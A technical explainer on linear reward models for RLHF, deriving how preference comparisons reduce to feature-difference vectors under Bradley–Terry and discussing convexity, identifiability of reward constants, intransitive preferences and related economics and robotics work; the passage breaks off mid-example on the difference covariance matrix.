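# Linear reward models and the treatment of preference comparisons as feature differences

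## How reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is trained to score the responses people prefer above the ones they reject. Developers use reward models to shape large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of its responses and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. The reward model replaces the human judge in this last step because the step needs far more judgments than people could supply.

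Many theoretical treatments of reward models, and some practical ones, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response. Under that assumption, each human judgment reduces to one vector, the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

The use of comparisons to train deep neural networks goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). One task was to make a simulated robot do a backflip, which is hard to score with a formula. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train the backflip. In some domains people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

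Comparisons are used partly because absolute scores are hard to calibrate. A rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as Zhao (2026) puts it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate. Raters also differ in how generous they are, and the same rater may drift over an afternoon. A comparison avoids both problems because the rater applies the same standard to both responses.

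Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people judge items more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some people gave a number for every item, while others saw the items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into orderings so that they could count errors in both groups. Comparing was faster and produced fewer errors on all seven tasks. For distances between cities, people who compared directly got 17% of the orderings wrong, against 46% for the orderings derived from numerical estimates, and they took a median of 84 seconds, against 305 for those who scored. Shah and colleagues propose that people do not compare two things by scoring each of them first, even though two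 scores would be enough to determine the comparison.

The advantage of comparisons was much smaller on the two tasks most like judging a chatbot. People disagreed with each other 29% of the time when comparing product taglines and 31% when scoring them. For the relevance of search results, the figures were 22% and 27%. (These are rates of disagreement rather than error because the tasks have no right answer.) A comparison also carries only one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 carries several. In the mathematical analysis by Shah and colleagues, comparisons are therefore better only when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores.

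AI judges, which many teams now use in place of people, showed a similar pattern in a recent test. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, had two language models assess replies to people seeking advice, for example by how comforting or challenging each reply was. The judges agreed on the ordering of 88% of pairs when they compared each reply directly with a human-written one, but only 75% when they scored the replies separately.

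Comparisons introduce distortions of their own. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI evaluators, putting responses side by side amplifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and a reward model that gives each response a single number can't reproduce that pattern.

### What a preference pair records

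A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response the judge preferred. The prompt is usually written x, the preferred response y⁺, and the rejected one y⁻. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the second answer.

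The pair doesn't record why the rater chose that response. The rater may have valued the correct name, the caution, or simply the fuller reply. The pair usually doesn't record the strength of the preference either. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one response, in some early projects on an eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to keep only the direction. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength in training as an extra term, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements. "Preferred" means only better than the alternative, so the two responses may both be wrong.

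Researchers must also decide how to handle ties. Christiano and colleagues recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs that people could not compare. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for culturally appropriate behaviour and dropped all ties. Preference labels can also be derived from an AI's grades of individual responses. In *CRISP*, an AI evaluator graded every response from 1 to 5, and the researchers then paired higher-graded responses with lower-graded ones to the same question.

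A preference label records a rater's judgment rather than an objectively correct answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that raters work under instructions and time pressure and that two reasonable raters may disagree. A rater may choose a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong.

### From language model to reward model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Its final layer normally turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace this layer with a much smaller one called a linear head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products. The part of the model below the head is called the backbone.

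The text of the prompt and the response goes through the backbone together, and the head usually takes the hidden state of the last token. Language models of this kind work from left to right, so only the last position has the whole prompt and the whole response behind it. That hidden state is the feature vector of the response, written φ(x, y), and the function φ that produces it is the feature map. With w for the weight vector in the head, the reward is

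r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y),

where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". Some implementations add a constant.

Liu and colleagues list the length of the feature vector for several models: 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The backbone learned to compute the numbers in the vector while it learned to predict text, and nobody assigned them meanings.

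Researchers still use this design. Yuan and colleagues applied it to backbones with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which accompanies an open dataset of human preferences, uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and converts the hidden state at the end of the response into one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes the same design with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

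Ordinary training changes both the head and the backbone. Yuan and colleagues started with random weights in the head, then updated it together with the entire backbone. The feature vector for a given response therefore changes during training. Features that change in this way are trained features.

The alternative is to freeze the backbone, leaving all its parameters unchanged, and fit only the head. The same text then gives the same vector throughout training, and the features are called frozen. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, tried both approaches. Their frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model produced a vector of 2,048 features, so they had about as many weights to fit. People often freeze the backbone to save computation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes to keep updating the reward model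 during reinforcement learning, when retraining all of it would take too much computation, so it updates only the head. Theorists instead use fixed features to make the mathematics tractable. Yao and colleagues assume them "for simplicity" and add in a footnote that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that popularised RLHF for language models, had a trainable feature map.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loss

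The head returns numbers but the data contain only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that one item wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its reward, then for two responses with rewards r₁ and r₂

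P(first preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the higher-reward option's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

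If p is the probability that the judge prefers the first response, the odds of that preference are p/(1−p). Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of these odds, called the log-odds, equals the reward gap r₁ − r₂. Each additional unit of reward gap therefore multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

Zhao defends the model as a tractable way to get from labels to an objective, but does not claim that human values are a single number or that choices follow a logistic curve. In the model, the chance of a mistaken answer approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues found this too optimistic because people make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the choice. They therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of a correct answer at 95%.

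To fit the reward model, developers use maximum likelihood: they look for the parameters under which the observed choices are most probable. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses and 89 of them choose the first. The likelihood is highest when the predicted probability is 0.89, which means a reward gap of log(0.89/0.11), or about 2.1. Real datasets rarely have a hundred labels on one pair, so the fit has to pool evidence from many different prompts. For n preference pairs the quantity to minimise is

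L = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ).

This is the logistic loss. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign makes smaller values better. Gradient descent trains the model through many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is minus the probability that the model gives to the rejected response. Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round therefore affect the parameters much more than pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently, which have almost no effect.

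### An example with two features

A reward model with two features chosen by a person is easier to think about than one with thousands of unlabelled numbers. Christiano and colleagues contrast their neural networks with earlier work by Akrour and others, who studied problems small enough that they could assume the reward was linear in hand-coded features.

Let the first feature be the number of correct facts in a response, and the second be the response's length in hundreds of words. For the same question, response A contains three correct facts in 100 words, and response B contains one in 200. The weight vector is (0.8, −0.5), so each correct fact adds 0.8 to the reward and each hundred words subtracts 0.5.

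| Response | Correct facts | Length (hundreds of words) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.9 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.2 |

The reward gap is 1.9 − (−0.2) = 2.1, and σ(2.1) is about 0.89, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 89% of the time. If the rater does choose A, the pair adds 0.12 to the sum in the loss. If the rater chooses B, perhaps because the longer answer looked more thorough, the pair adds 2.2.

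Subtracting the features first is a shorter way to get the same number: (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). Response A has two more correct facts and is a hundred words shorter. Applying the weights once to this difference gives 0.8 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 2.1. The gap is the same, so the probability and the loss are too. Fitting the weights therefore requires only the vector (2, −1), not the two responses.

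This subtraction is valid only under several assumptions, including that the reward is a weighted sum and that the same features and weights apply to both responses. It discards the feature values of the individual responses. A response with seven correct facts in 400 words and another with five in 500 also differ by (2, −1), so the difference vector doesn't show whether the choice was between two thorough answers or two thin ones.

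## From a linear reward to a feature difference

Subtracting one feature vector from the other in the two-feature example relied on five assumptions about how people choose and how a reward model computes its features. The derivation introduces them one at a time.

### The derivation

The derivation starts by assuming that each response y to a prompt x has a scalar reward r(x, y), which does not depend on the response y′ it is compared with.

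The second assumption is that the probability of a choice depends on the two rewards only through the gap between them:

P(y preferred to y′) = F( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ),

where F is an increasing function with F(t) + F(−t) = 1. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function σ for F. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had used the cumulative normal curve in 1927. The allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for random answers also fits, since it only changes the shape of F. What the assumption excludes is a judge who is more reliable on some prompts than on others. A gap of 1 has to mean the same 73% for a medical question as for a poem.

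The third assumption is linearity, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y). The gap then becomes

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = w·φ(x, y) − w·φ(x, y′)

= Σ wₖ φₖ(x, y) − Σ wₖ φₖ(x, y′)

= Σ wₖ ( φₖ(x, y) − φₖ(x, y′) )

= w·( φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) ),

with the sums running over the features k.

Taking wₖ outside the bracket requires the same weights for both responses. This is a mild assumption within one pair, because the prompt and the judge are the same. But training pools thousands of pairs from different prompts and different people. Suppose the weights varied with the prompt, so that the reward was w(x)·φ(x, y). Each pair would still reduce to a difference vector, but the vectors from a coding question and a request for a poem would carry information about different weights. Fitting one regression to all the pairs therefore requires a fourth assumption, that a single w applies to every prompt and every person.

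The fifth assumption is that each response's features are computed without looking at the other response. A backbone that processes the prompt with one response at a time satisfies this assumption. A human rater might violate it, since a response can seem detailed only because the other one is terse. The features would then have the form φ(x, y; y′). One could still subtract them, but the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C would no longer equal the difference between A and C.

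If y is the response the judge preferred, the vector in the last bracket is the feature difference z. Under Bradley–Terry the probability of the observed choice is σ(w·z), and the training loss becomes

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(w·zᵢ).

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) arrive at the same expression in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. They point out that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in w, so standard algorithms can find its minimum. This convexity depends on the features staying fixed.

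### Logistic regression without an intercept

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. It normally includes an intercept, a constant b that makes the probability of "yes" σ(w·input + b). Here b has to be zero, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the difference d between them, and the probabilities σ(w·d + b) and σ(−w·d + b) add up to 1 only if b = 0. A rater who favours whichever response is on the left would produce a nonzero b, but that bias comes from the response's position on the screen and doesn't belong in the reward.

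Das and colleagues keep each pair in the order the rater saw it and record the choice as 1 or 0. One can instead point every difference vector from the rejected response to the preferred one, which makes every label 1. Because 1 − σ(t) = σ(−t), a pair with label 0 contributes as much to the loss as the reversed pair with label 1, so the two methods are equivalent if the model has no intercept. Some software adds an intercept b by default, and with the second method the program can then push the loss towards zero by making b very large and leaving the weights w at zero.

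In this model, the log-odds are linear in the features, but the probabilities are not. Das and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that both the reward and a response's chance of beating a randomly chosen rival are linear in the same features, which is generally false under Bradley–Terry.

Preferences are also transitive. For three responses A, B and C to the same prompt, the differences satisfy z_AC = z_AB + z_BC, so the log-odds add too. If the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 0.5 for B over C, they must be 1.5 for A over C. The corresponding probabilities are 73%, 62% and 82%. Reward gaps add in the same way for any scalar reward, linear or not.

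### Comparisons as half-spaces

Suppose raters always choose the response with the higher reward. Each comparison then implies that w·z > 0. The weight vectors with w·z = 0 form a line through the origin if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane if there are more. This boundary is perpendicular to z, and the true w lies in the half-space on the side that z points to.

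In the example with correct facts and length, the difference (2, −1) requires 2w₁ − w₂ > 0, which half of all possible directions for w satisfy. Suppose that in a second pair the rater prefers a response with one fewer correct fact and 200 fewer words, so that z = (−1, −2). This requires −w₁ − 2w₂ > 0. Because the two differences are perpendicular, a quarter of the directions satisfy both conditions, including the direction of the weights (0.8, −0.5).

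The weight vectors that satisfy all the constraints form a convex cone. If w is a solution, so is 10w, and so is the sum of any two solutions. Noiseless comparisons can therefore only reveal the direction of w. When comparisons are noisy, the half-spaces become soft constraints. Under Bradley–Terry, a weight vector on the wrong side of a boundary remains possible, but its loss grows roughly in proportion to the margin by which it scores the rejected response above the preferred one.

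Researchers who teach robots from preferences use this geometry directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) scores car journeys by features such as duration, cost and peak acceleration. Its algorithm looks for the comparison that cuts the remaining region in half, then creates two journeys that differ by the required vector. This works because only the difference between the journeys affects the answer. Nobody can reliably write two chatbot responses whose 4,096 features differ by a vector chosen in advance.

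*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) measures progress by the share of the remaining directions that a comparison eliminates. Eliminating half gives one bit of information, and eliminating three quarters gives two. A learner that picks its own questions can expect at most one bit per answer, because it doesn't know which side the answer will favour. A teacher who knows the true weights can pick a pair that eliminates more than half. In the paper's simulations, learners needed about half as many rounds when the teacher chose the pairs and knew exactly what the learner had already worked out.

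### When no weight vector fits

Sometimes the half-spaces have no point in common. Take three pairs, each from a different prompt, with the same two features as before:

| Pair | Preferred response, compared with the rejected one | Feature difference | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two more correct facts, 100 words shorter | (2, −1) | 2w₁ − w₂ > 0 |
| 2 | One correct fact fewer, 200 words longer | (−1, 2) | −w₁ + 2w₂ > 0 |
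| 3 | One correct fact fewer, 100 words shorter | (−1, −1) | −w₁ − w₂ > 0 |

Any two of these constraints are compatible, but adding all three gives 0 > 0, so no w satisfies them together. The choices don't form a cycle, since they involve six different responses, and a nonlinear scalar reward could account for all of them.

In general, some w satisfies every comparison exactly when zero lies outside the convex hull of the feature differences, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This follows from a theorem that Paul Gordan published in 1873. *Gordan's Theorem*, in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science (2013), states that for a matrix A, either Ax < 0 has a solution or Aᵀy = 0 has a solution with no negative entries and at least one positive entry, but not both. If the rows of A are the feature differences with their signs reversed, a solution to Ax <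 0 is a w that satisfies every comparison. If there is no such w, the differences multiplied by the entries of some such y sum to zero, and dividing y by the total of its entries turns that sum into a weighted average.

One direction of the proof uses the same addition as the example. If w·zᵢ > 0 for every i, any weighted average of the zᵢ also has a positive product with w, so it can't be zero. For the other direction, suppose zero is outside the hull, and let p be the point of the hull closest to zero. Every z in the hull then satisfies p·z ≥ p·p > 0, since otherwise moving from p towards z would bring us closer to zero. So w = p satisfies all the comparisons.

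Preference cycles always fail this test. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three feature differences add up to zero whatever the features are. Comparisons from two raters who disagree about a pair also fail, because their differences are z and −z. Real datasets contain many such disagreements, which is one reason to fit probabilities instead of strict inequalities.

Passing the test, however, is weak evidence that the reward is linear. If the differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, some w satisfies w·zᵢ = 1 for all of them. With 4,096 features and a thousand comparisons of different responses, this will usually be possible even if the labels come from coin flips. When some w fits every comparison, the logistic loss also has no minimum, because doubling w always lowers it. Das and colleagues avoid this by limiting the length of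 w.

### Why subtraction requires linearity

If the reward is linear, the reward gap depends only on the difference between the feature vectors. The converse also holds under mild conditions, except that the reward may include a constant term.

To state this exactly, let f(u) be the reward of a response with feature vector u, and let D be the set of possible feature vectors. Assume that f is continuous and that D is open and convex: every point of D has some room around it in all directions, and the straight line between any two points of D stays inside D. Suppose there is a function g such that

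f(u) − f(v) = g(u − v) for all u and v in D.

Then f(u) = w·u + c for some vector w and some constant c.

For the proof, start at any point u₀ in D and take two steps, p and q, both small enough to stay inside D. The reward gained over the two steps together is the sum of the gains from each:

g(p + q) = f(u₀ + p + q) − f(u₀)

= [ f(u₀ + p + q) − f(u₀ + p) ] + [ f(u₀ + p) − f(u₀) ]

= g(q) + g(p).

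This is Cauchy's functional equation, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy analysed in 1821. Dividing a step p into n equal parts gives g(p) = n·g(p/n), so one part contributes g(p)/n and m parts contribute (m/n)·g(p). Since f is continuous, g is too, so g(tp) = t·g(p) holds for every number t between 0 and 1, not just for fractions. Reversing a step reverses the sign of g.

Therefore, if only feature k changes, the reward changes by a constant wₖ times that change. Any small step is a sum of steps along the individual features, so g(p) = w₁p₁ + … + w_d p_d = w·p.

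To reach an arbitrary point u in D, we divide the line segment from u₀ to u into N equal steps, each short enough for this formula to apply. Each step adds w·(u − u₀)/N to the reward because g is the same function everywhere in D. Summing the steps gives f(u) − f(u₀) = w·(u − u₀), so f(u) = w·u + c, where the constant c = f(u₀) − w·u₀ cancels in every comparison.

Continuity is a reasonable assumption because the networks that produce rewards compute continuous functions. Without some such condition, the result is false. Reem (2010), in *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it*, describes the nonlinear solutions that Georg Hamel constructed in 1905, whose graphs come arbitrarily close to every point in the plane. Reem also proves a version of the theorem under a much weaker condition than continuity. This version starts from the midpoint rule f((u + v)/2) = (f(u) +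 f(v))/2, which follows from our hypothesis because the step from u to the midpoint equals the step from the midpoint to v.

The shape of D matters more, though D doesn't have to be convex. *Equivariant Perturbation in Gomory and Johnson's Infinite Group Problem. III* (2014) cites a result by Baker and Radó that covers open regions in which a path joins any two points. The conclusion can fail if D is in separate pieces. For example, refusals and full answers might form two compact clusters of feature vectors, far apart, and the reward might be the same linear function on both clusters plus a bonus of 5 for full answers. The size of a difference vector shows whether the two responses came from the same cluster, so the reward gap still depends only on the difference, even though the reward is not linear over both clusters.

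In a finite dataset where no two pairs of responses have exactly the same feature difference, every reward function satisfies the hypothesis trivially, because g can take a separate value for each pair. The theorem concerns a rule that is supposed to hold across a whole region of feature space, including for responses that nobody has compared yet. A reward model is such a rule, since it has to score new text.

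Linearity also affects the size of the gap between two rewards, and hence the probability of each choice. If raters made no errors and only the winner mattered, any increasing function of a linear reward would predict the same choices. For example, e^(w·φ) ranks all responses in the same order as w·φ, although its gaps depend on more than the feature difference. When choice probabilities depend on the gap, the reward must be linear for the feature difference to determine them. A reward that peaks at an ideal length is not linear in length, because a rater with that preference may welcome another hundred words in a short answer and dislike them in a long one.

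### Comparing by differences without a reward

The converse also assumes that a scalar reward exists. Without this assumption, people can compare responses feature by feature and still have preferences that no scalar reward reproduces.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this possibility. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, contrasts two ways of choosing between options with several attributes. In the additive model, a person adds up the value of each option's attributes and then compares the totals. In the additive difference model, the person compares the options on one attribute at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. In the notation used here, the person prefers the first option if

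h₁(d₁) + h₂(d₂) + … + hₙ(dₙ) > 0,

where dₖ is the difference on feature k and hₖ is a continuous, increasing function with hₖ(−d) = −hₖ(d). If hₖ(d) = wₖd for every feature, the sum is w·d and the two models agree. Otherwise a large difference can matter more, or less, than the same difference taken in small steps.

Tversky's three-option example shows what can go wrong. Here his numbers describe three responses, with correct facts and clarity as the features:

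| Response | Correct facts | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the judge cubes the difference in correct facts, which gives large gaps disproportionate weight, and adds the difference in clarity unchanged. Comparing A with B gives (−1)³ + 2 = 1, so the judge prefers A. Comparing B with C also gives 1, so the judge prefers B. But comparing C with A gives 2³ − 4 = 4, so the judge prefers C. The preferences form a cycle, even though each choice depends only on the feature difference and swapping the responses reverses the result, as it should. Tversky's own version uses a sharp threshold, with an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants if their intelligence scores differ by more than a set amount, and otherwise the more experienced one.

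He proved exactly when an additive difference model avoids cycles. With one feature, it always does. With two, the functions must be the same up to a change of scale, so that h₁(d) = h₂(td) for some positive t. With three or more, every function must be linear.

Cubing every difference shows why the third feature matters. With two features, d₁³ + d₂³ is positive exactly when d₁ + d₂ is, so the choices match those of a linear reward. With three, suppose A differs from B by (5, −4, −3) and B differs from C by (−4, 5, −3). Both sums of cubes are 34, so A beats B and B beats C. But A differs from C by (1, 1, −6), and the sum of cubes is −214, so C beats A. Tversky's proof for three or more features again arrives at Cauchy's equation. He shows that the functions have to be additive if a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is always indifferent between A and C.

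A network that applies a nonlinear function to z may predict choices better than w·z. But its predicted preferences can form cycles, in which case it doesn't supply the single score per response that reinforcement learning uses.

It is less certain that people choose this way. Tversky offered Harvard students pairs of gambles in which the payoff fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in small steps while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. From 18 students, he selected eight whose early choices suggested a cycle and tested them over five weeks. Six showed intransitive patterns, and for five the result was statistically significant. One student chose the better-paying of two neighbouring gambles 75% to 85% of the time, but also chose the gamble with the best chance of winning over the one with the highest payoff 85% of the time. In a second experiment, with college applicants, 31% of the triples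 were intransitive, compared with the 20% expected if the underlying preferences were transitive and the choices noisy.

Four decades after Tversky's paper, a reply in the same journal, *Psychological Review*, re-examined his data along with those of more than 20 other studies. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) concludes that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals is still lacking. Tversky had designed his gambles to provoke cycles, and he thought that comparing attribute by attribute might approximate a person's true preferences very well in ordinary use. He expected people to compare this way mainly when they see the options one attribute at a time. A form that asks which response is more accurate, then which is clearer, seems closer to that condition than two blocks of text with one question underneath. Pooling data from people who are each consistent can also produce cycles.

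### Conditional logit, robots and bandits

Economists were using the linear difference form decades before anyone trained a chatbot with it. The economist Daniel McFadden set out the conditional logit model in a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). It gives the probability of choosing option j from a set as

P(j) = e^(w·φⱼ) / Σ e^(w·φₖ),

where the sum runs over all the options. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(w·φⱼ) leaves only feature differences. With two options, this is Bradley–Terry with a linear reward.

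The features in these models are measured attributes, or numerical functions of them, and the choices include where to live and how to travel to the shops. In a later survey, *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) gives two possible interpretations of the randomness. A person may draw new tastes at each choice, or each person may have fixed tastes and the researcher may sample people at random. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from a fitted probability of 73% whether every rater wavers or 27% of them firmly disagree.

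McFadden also describes a well-known failure of the model with more than two options. Suppose people are evenly split between a bicycle and a pony, and also between that bicycle and another of a different colour. All three options then have equal strength, so the model predicts that each will get a third of the choices when people see all three. But the pony would probably keep about half and the bicycles would share the rest, a problem that the pairwise choices don't reveal.

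Raters sometimes rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses two ways of using a ranking of K responses. One applies the conditional logit formula repeatedly, first to the top choice among all K, then to the next among those left. The other, which InstructGPT used, splits the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats each as a Bradley–Terry comparison. Both recover the weights if the model is true, but the repeated formula has less random error.

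In robotics, the reward usually scores a trajectory, the whole course of a robot's movement, and the features summarise that trajectory. Shi and Knox say the closest work to their own is from 2017, by Dorsa Sadigh and others, who chose questions to shrink the set of possible weights. Shi and Knox defend the linear form with Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that it keeps the computation feasible and that any nonlinearity can go into the features.

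Zhu et al. and Das et al. take the form from the theory of bandits, which studies how to learn from the results of choices. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward. In a dueling bandit, it picks two actions and learns only which one won. If prompts are situations and responses are actions, a preference pair is one round of a contextual dueling bandit. Both groups assume frozen features.

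## What comparisons can and cannot determine

If the linear model is exactly right, the features are fixed and raters choose according to Bradley–Terry with a true weight vector w*. Even then, unlimited data may leave part of w* unknown, because two weight vectors predict the same choices if they give the same product w·z for every feature difference z in the data.

### Whatever both responses share

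Take any reward r(x, y) and add a term b(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The reward gap stays the same:

[ r(x, y⁺) + b(x) ] − [ r(x, y⁻) + b(x) ] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Zhao states as a proposition that both rewards therefore give exactly the same preference probabilities. This holds for any function b and for any scalar reward, linear or not.

Individual features cancel in the same way. Suppose we add a third feature, the difficulty of the question from 1 to 10, to the example with correct facts and length. Both responses answer the same question, so the third entry of z is always 0, and the weight on difficulty could be 5 or −5 without changing any prediction. Training doesn't determine this weight either. With frozen features, the gradient of the logistic loss is a weighted sum of the difference vectors, so gradient descent on this loss never changes the weight on difficulty. The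 weight keeps its initial value, which is often random, or shrinks towards zero if the developers penalise large weights. If a reward model gives 7 to an answer about tax law and 3 to a poem, part of that gap may come from the initialisation.

Features that combine the prompt with the response can differ between two responses to the same prompt, so subtraction doesn't always cancel them. One such feature equals the response's length, in hundreds of words, if the prompt asks for a brief answer, and 0 otherwise. With a weight of −0.1 on length and −1.2 on this feature, another hundred words lowers the reward by 1.3 when the user asked for brevity and by 0.1 when they didn't. In a linear reward model with a single weight vector w, the prompt can affect which response gets the higher reward only through features like this one.

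### When the missing constant matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward partially identifiable if several reward functions fit the data equally well even with infinite data. It treats this ambiguity as harmless for a particular use if all of those functions lead to the same result.

Ranking several answers to one prompt passes the test, since b(x) raises or lowers all of them together. So does the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. The best policy for that objective is

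π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/η) / Z(x),

where η sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding b(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(b(x)/η), so the policy doesn't change.

Preference comparisons cannot determine whether a response's score clears an absolute threshold. In the two-feature example, response A scored 1.9 and response B scored −0.2. If a developer blocks every response with a negative score, B is blocked, but adding 1 to both scores lets B through and fits the preference data just as well. Latham and Moharrami (2026) meet this problem in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, where a policy has to maximise one group's reward while keeping a second group's average reward above a minimum. They point out that the minimum has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point of the reward. The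 developer can instead require that the new policy beat the original model by some margin. The constant b(x) cancels from that requirement, but beating the original model by a margin is not the same as meeting an absolute minimum.

Comparing scores across prompts also fails. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring tenth of all prompt–response pairs as training examples is partly selecting prompts with a high b(x), which the preference data do not determine.

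Tasks of variable length have a related problem. In robotics and games, the reward model usually scores each step, and people compare two segments with the same number of steps. Adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same total to both segments, so the comparisons can't reveal the constant. In one grid world from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so it should take the shortest path. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and should avoid the goal forever. In the paper's experiments, the standard preference model performed catastrophically in grid worlds that end at a goal unless the researchers added a fix for the constant. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why researchers so often force every episode to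 have the same length.

A chatbot reward model normally avoids the problem by treating the whole response as one step. The problem would return for an agent whose reward model scored each action separately and added up the scores.

### What noisy choices reveal

Noise in a rater's choices makes comparisons more informative in principle. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. In both cases, a rater who never makes mistakes will prefer winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, so the rater's choices between outcomes don't show which action to take.

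Under Bradley–Terry, the size of the reward gap between two options can be inferred from how often people choose the worse one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare pieces of behaviour of any length with this kind of noise, the choice probabilities determine the reward for every possible step exactly. This rules out adding a constant to every step's reward, because the comparisons include a single step against an empty sequence, which has zero reward. If people compare only complete episodes, some ambiguity remains about how the reward is spread over time, but it doesn't affect which policy is best.

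These results assume infinite data and noise of exactly the right form. In the gambling example, a rater would prefer the safe outcome to the prize about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11. Nobody could estimate such rates from a real dataset, and careless clicks would be far more common. Comparisons reliably determine the size of a reward gap only when the gap is small enough for raters to disagree fairly often.

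### Directions in which the responses never differ

A feature can also vary from response to response and still have an undetermined weight, because the two responses in a pair never differ in it. The difference covariance shows where this happens. It is the matrix

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ zᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the n preference pairs. For any direction v, the number vᵀΣv is the average of (v·z)² over the pairs. If it is zero, no pair differs along v, and adding any multiple of v to w leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

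Suppose a developer worries that raters favour long answers and trims the responses in every pair to equal length. Three pairs then have the feature differences (2, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Writing the rows of the matrix one after the other, with a semicolon between them, we get

Σ = ( 2 0 ; 0 0 ).

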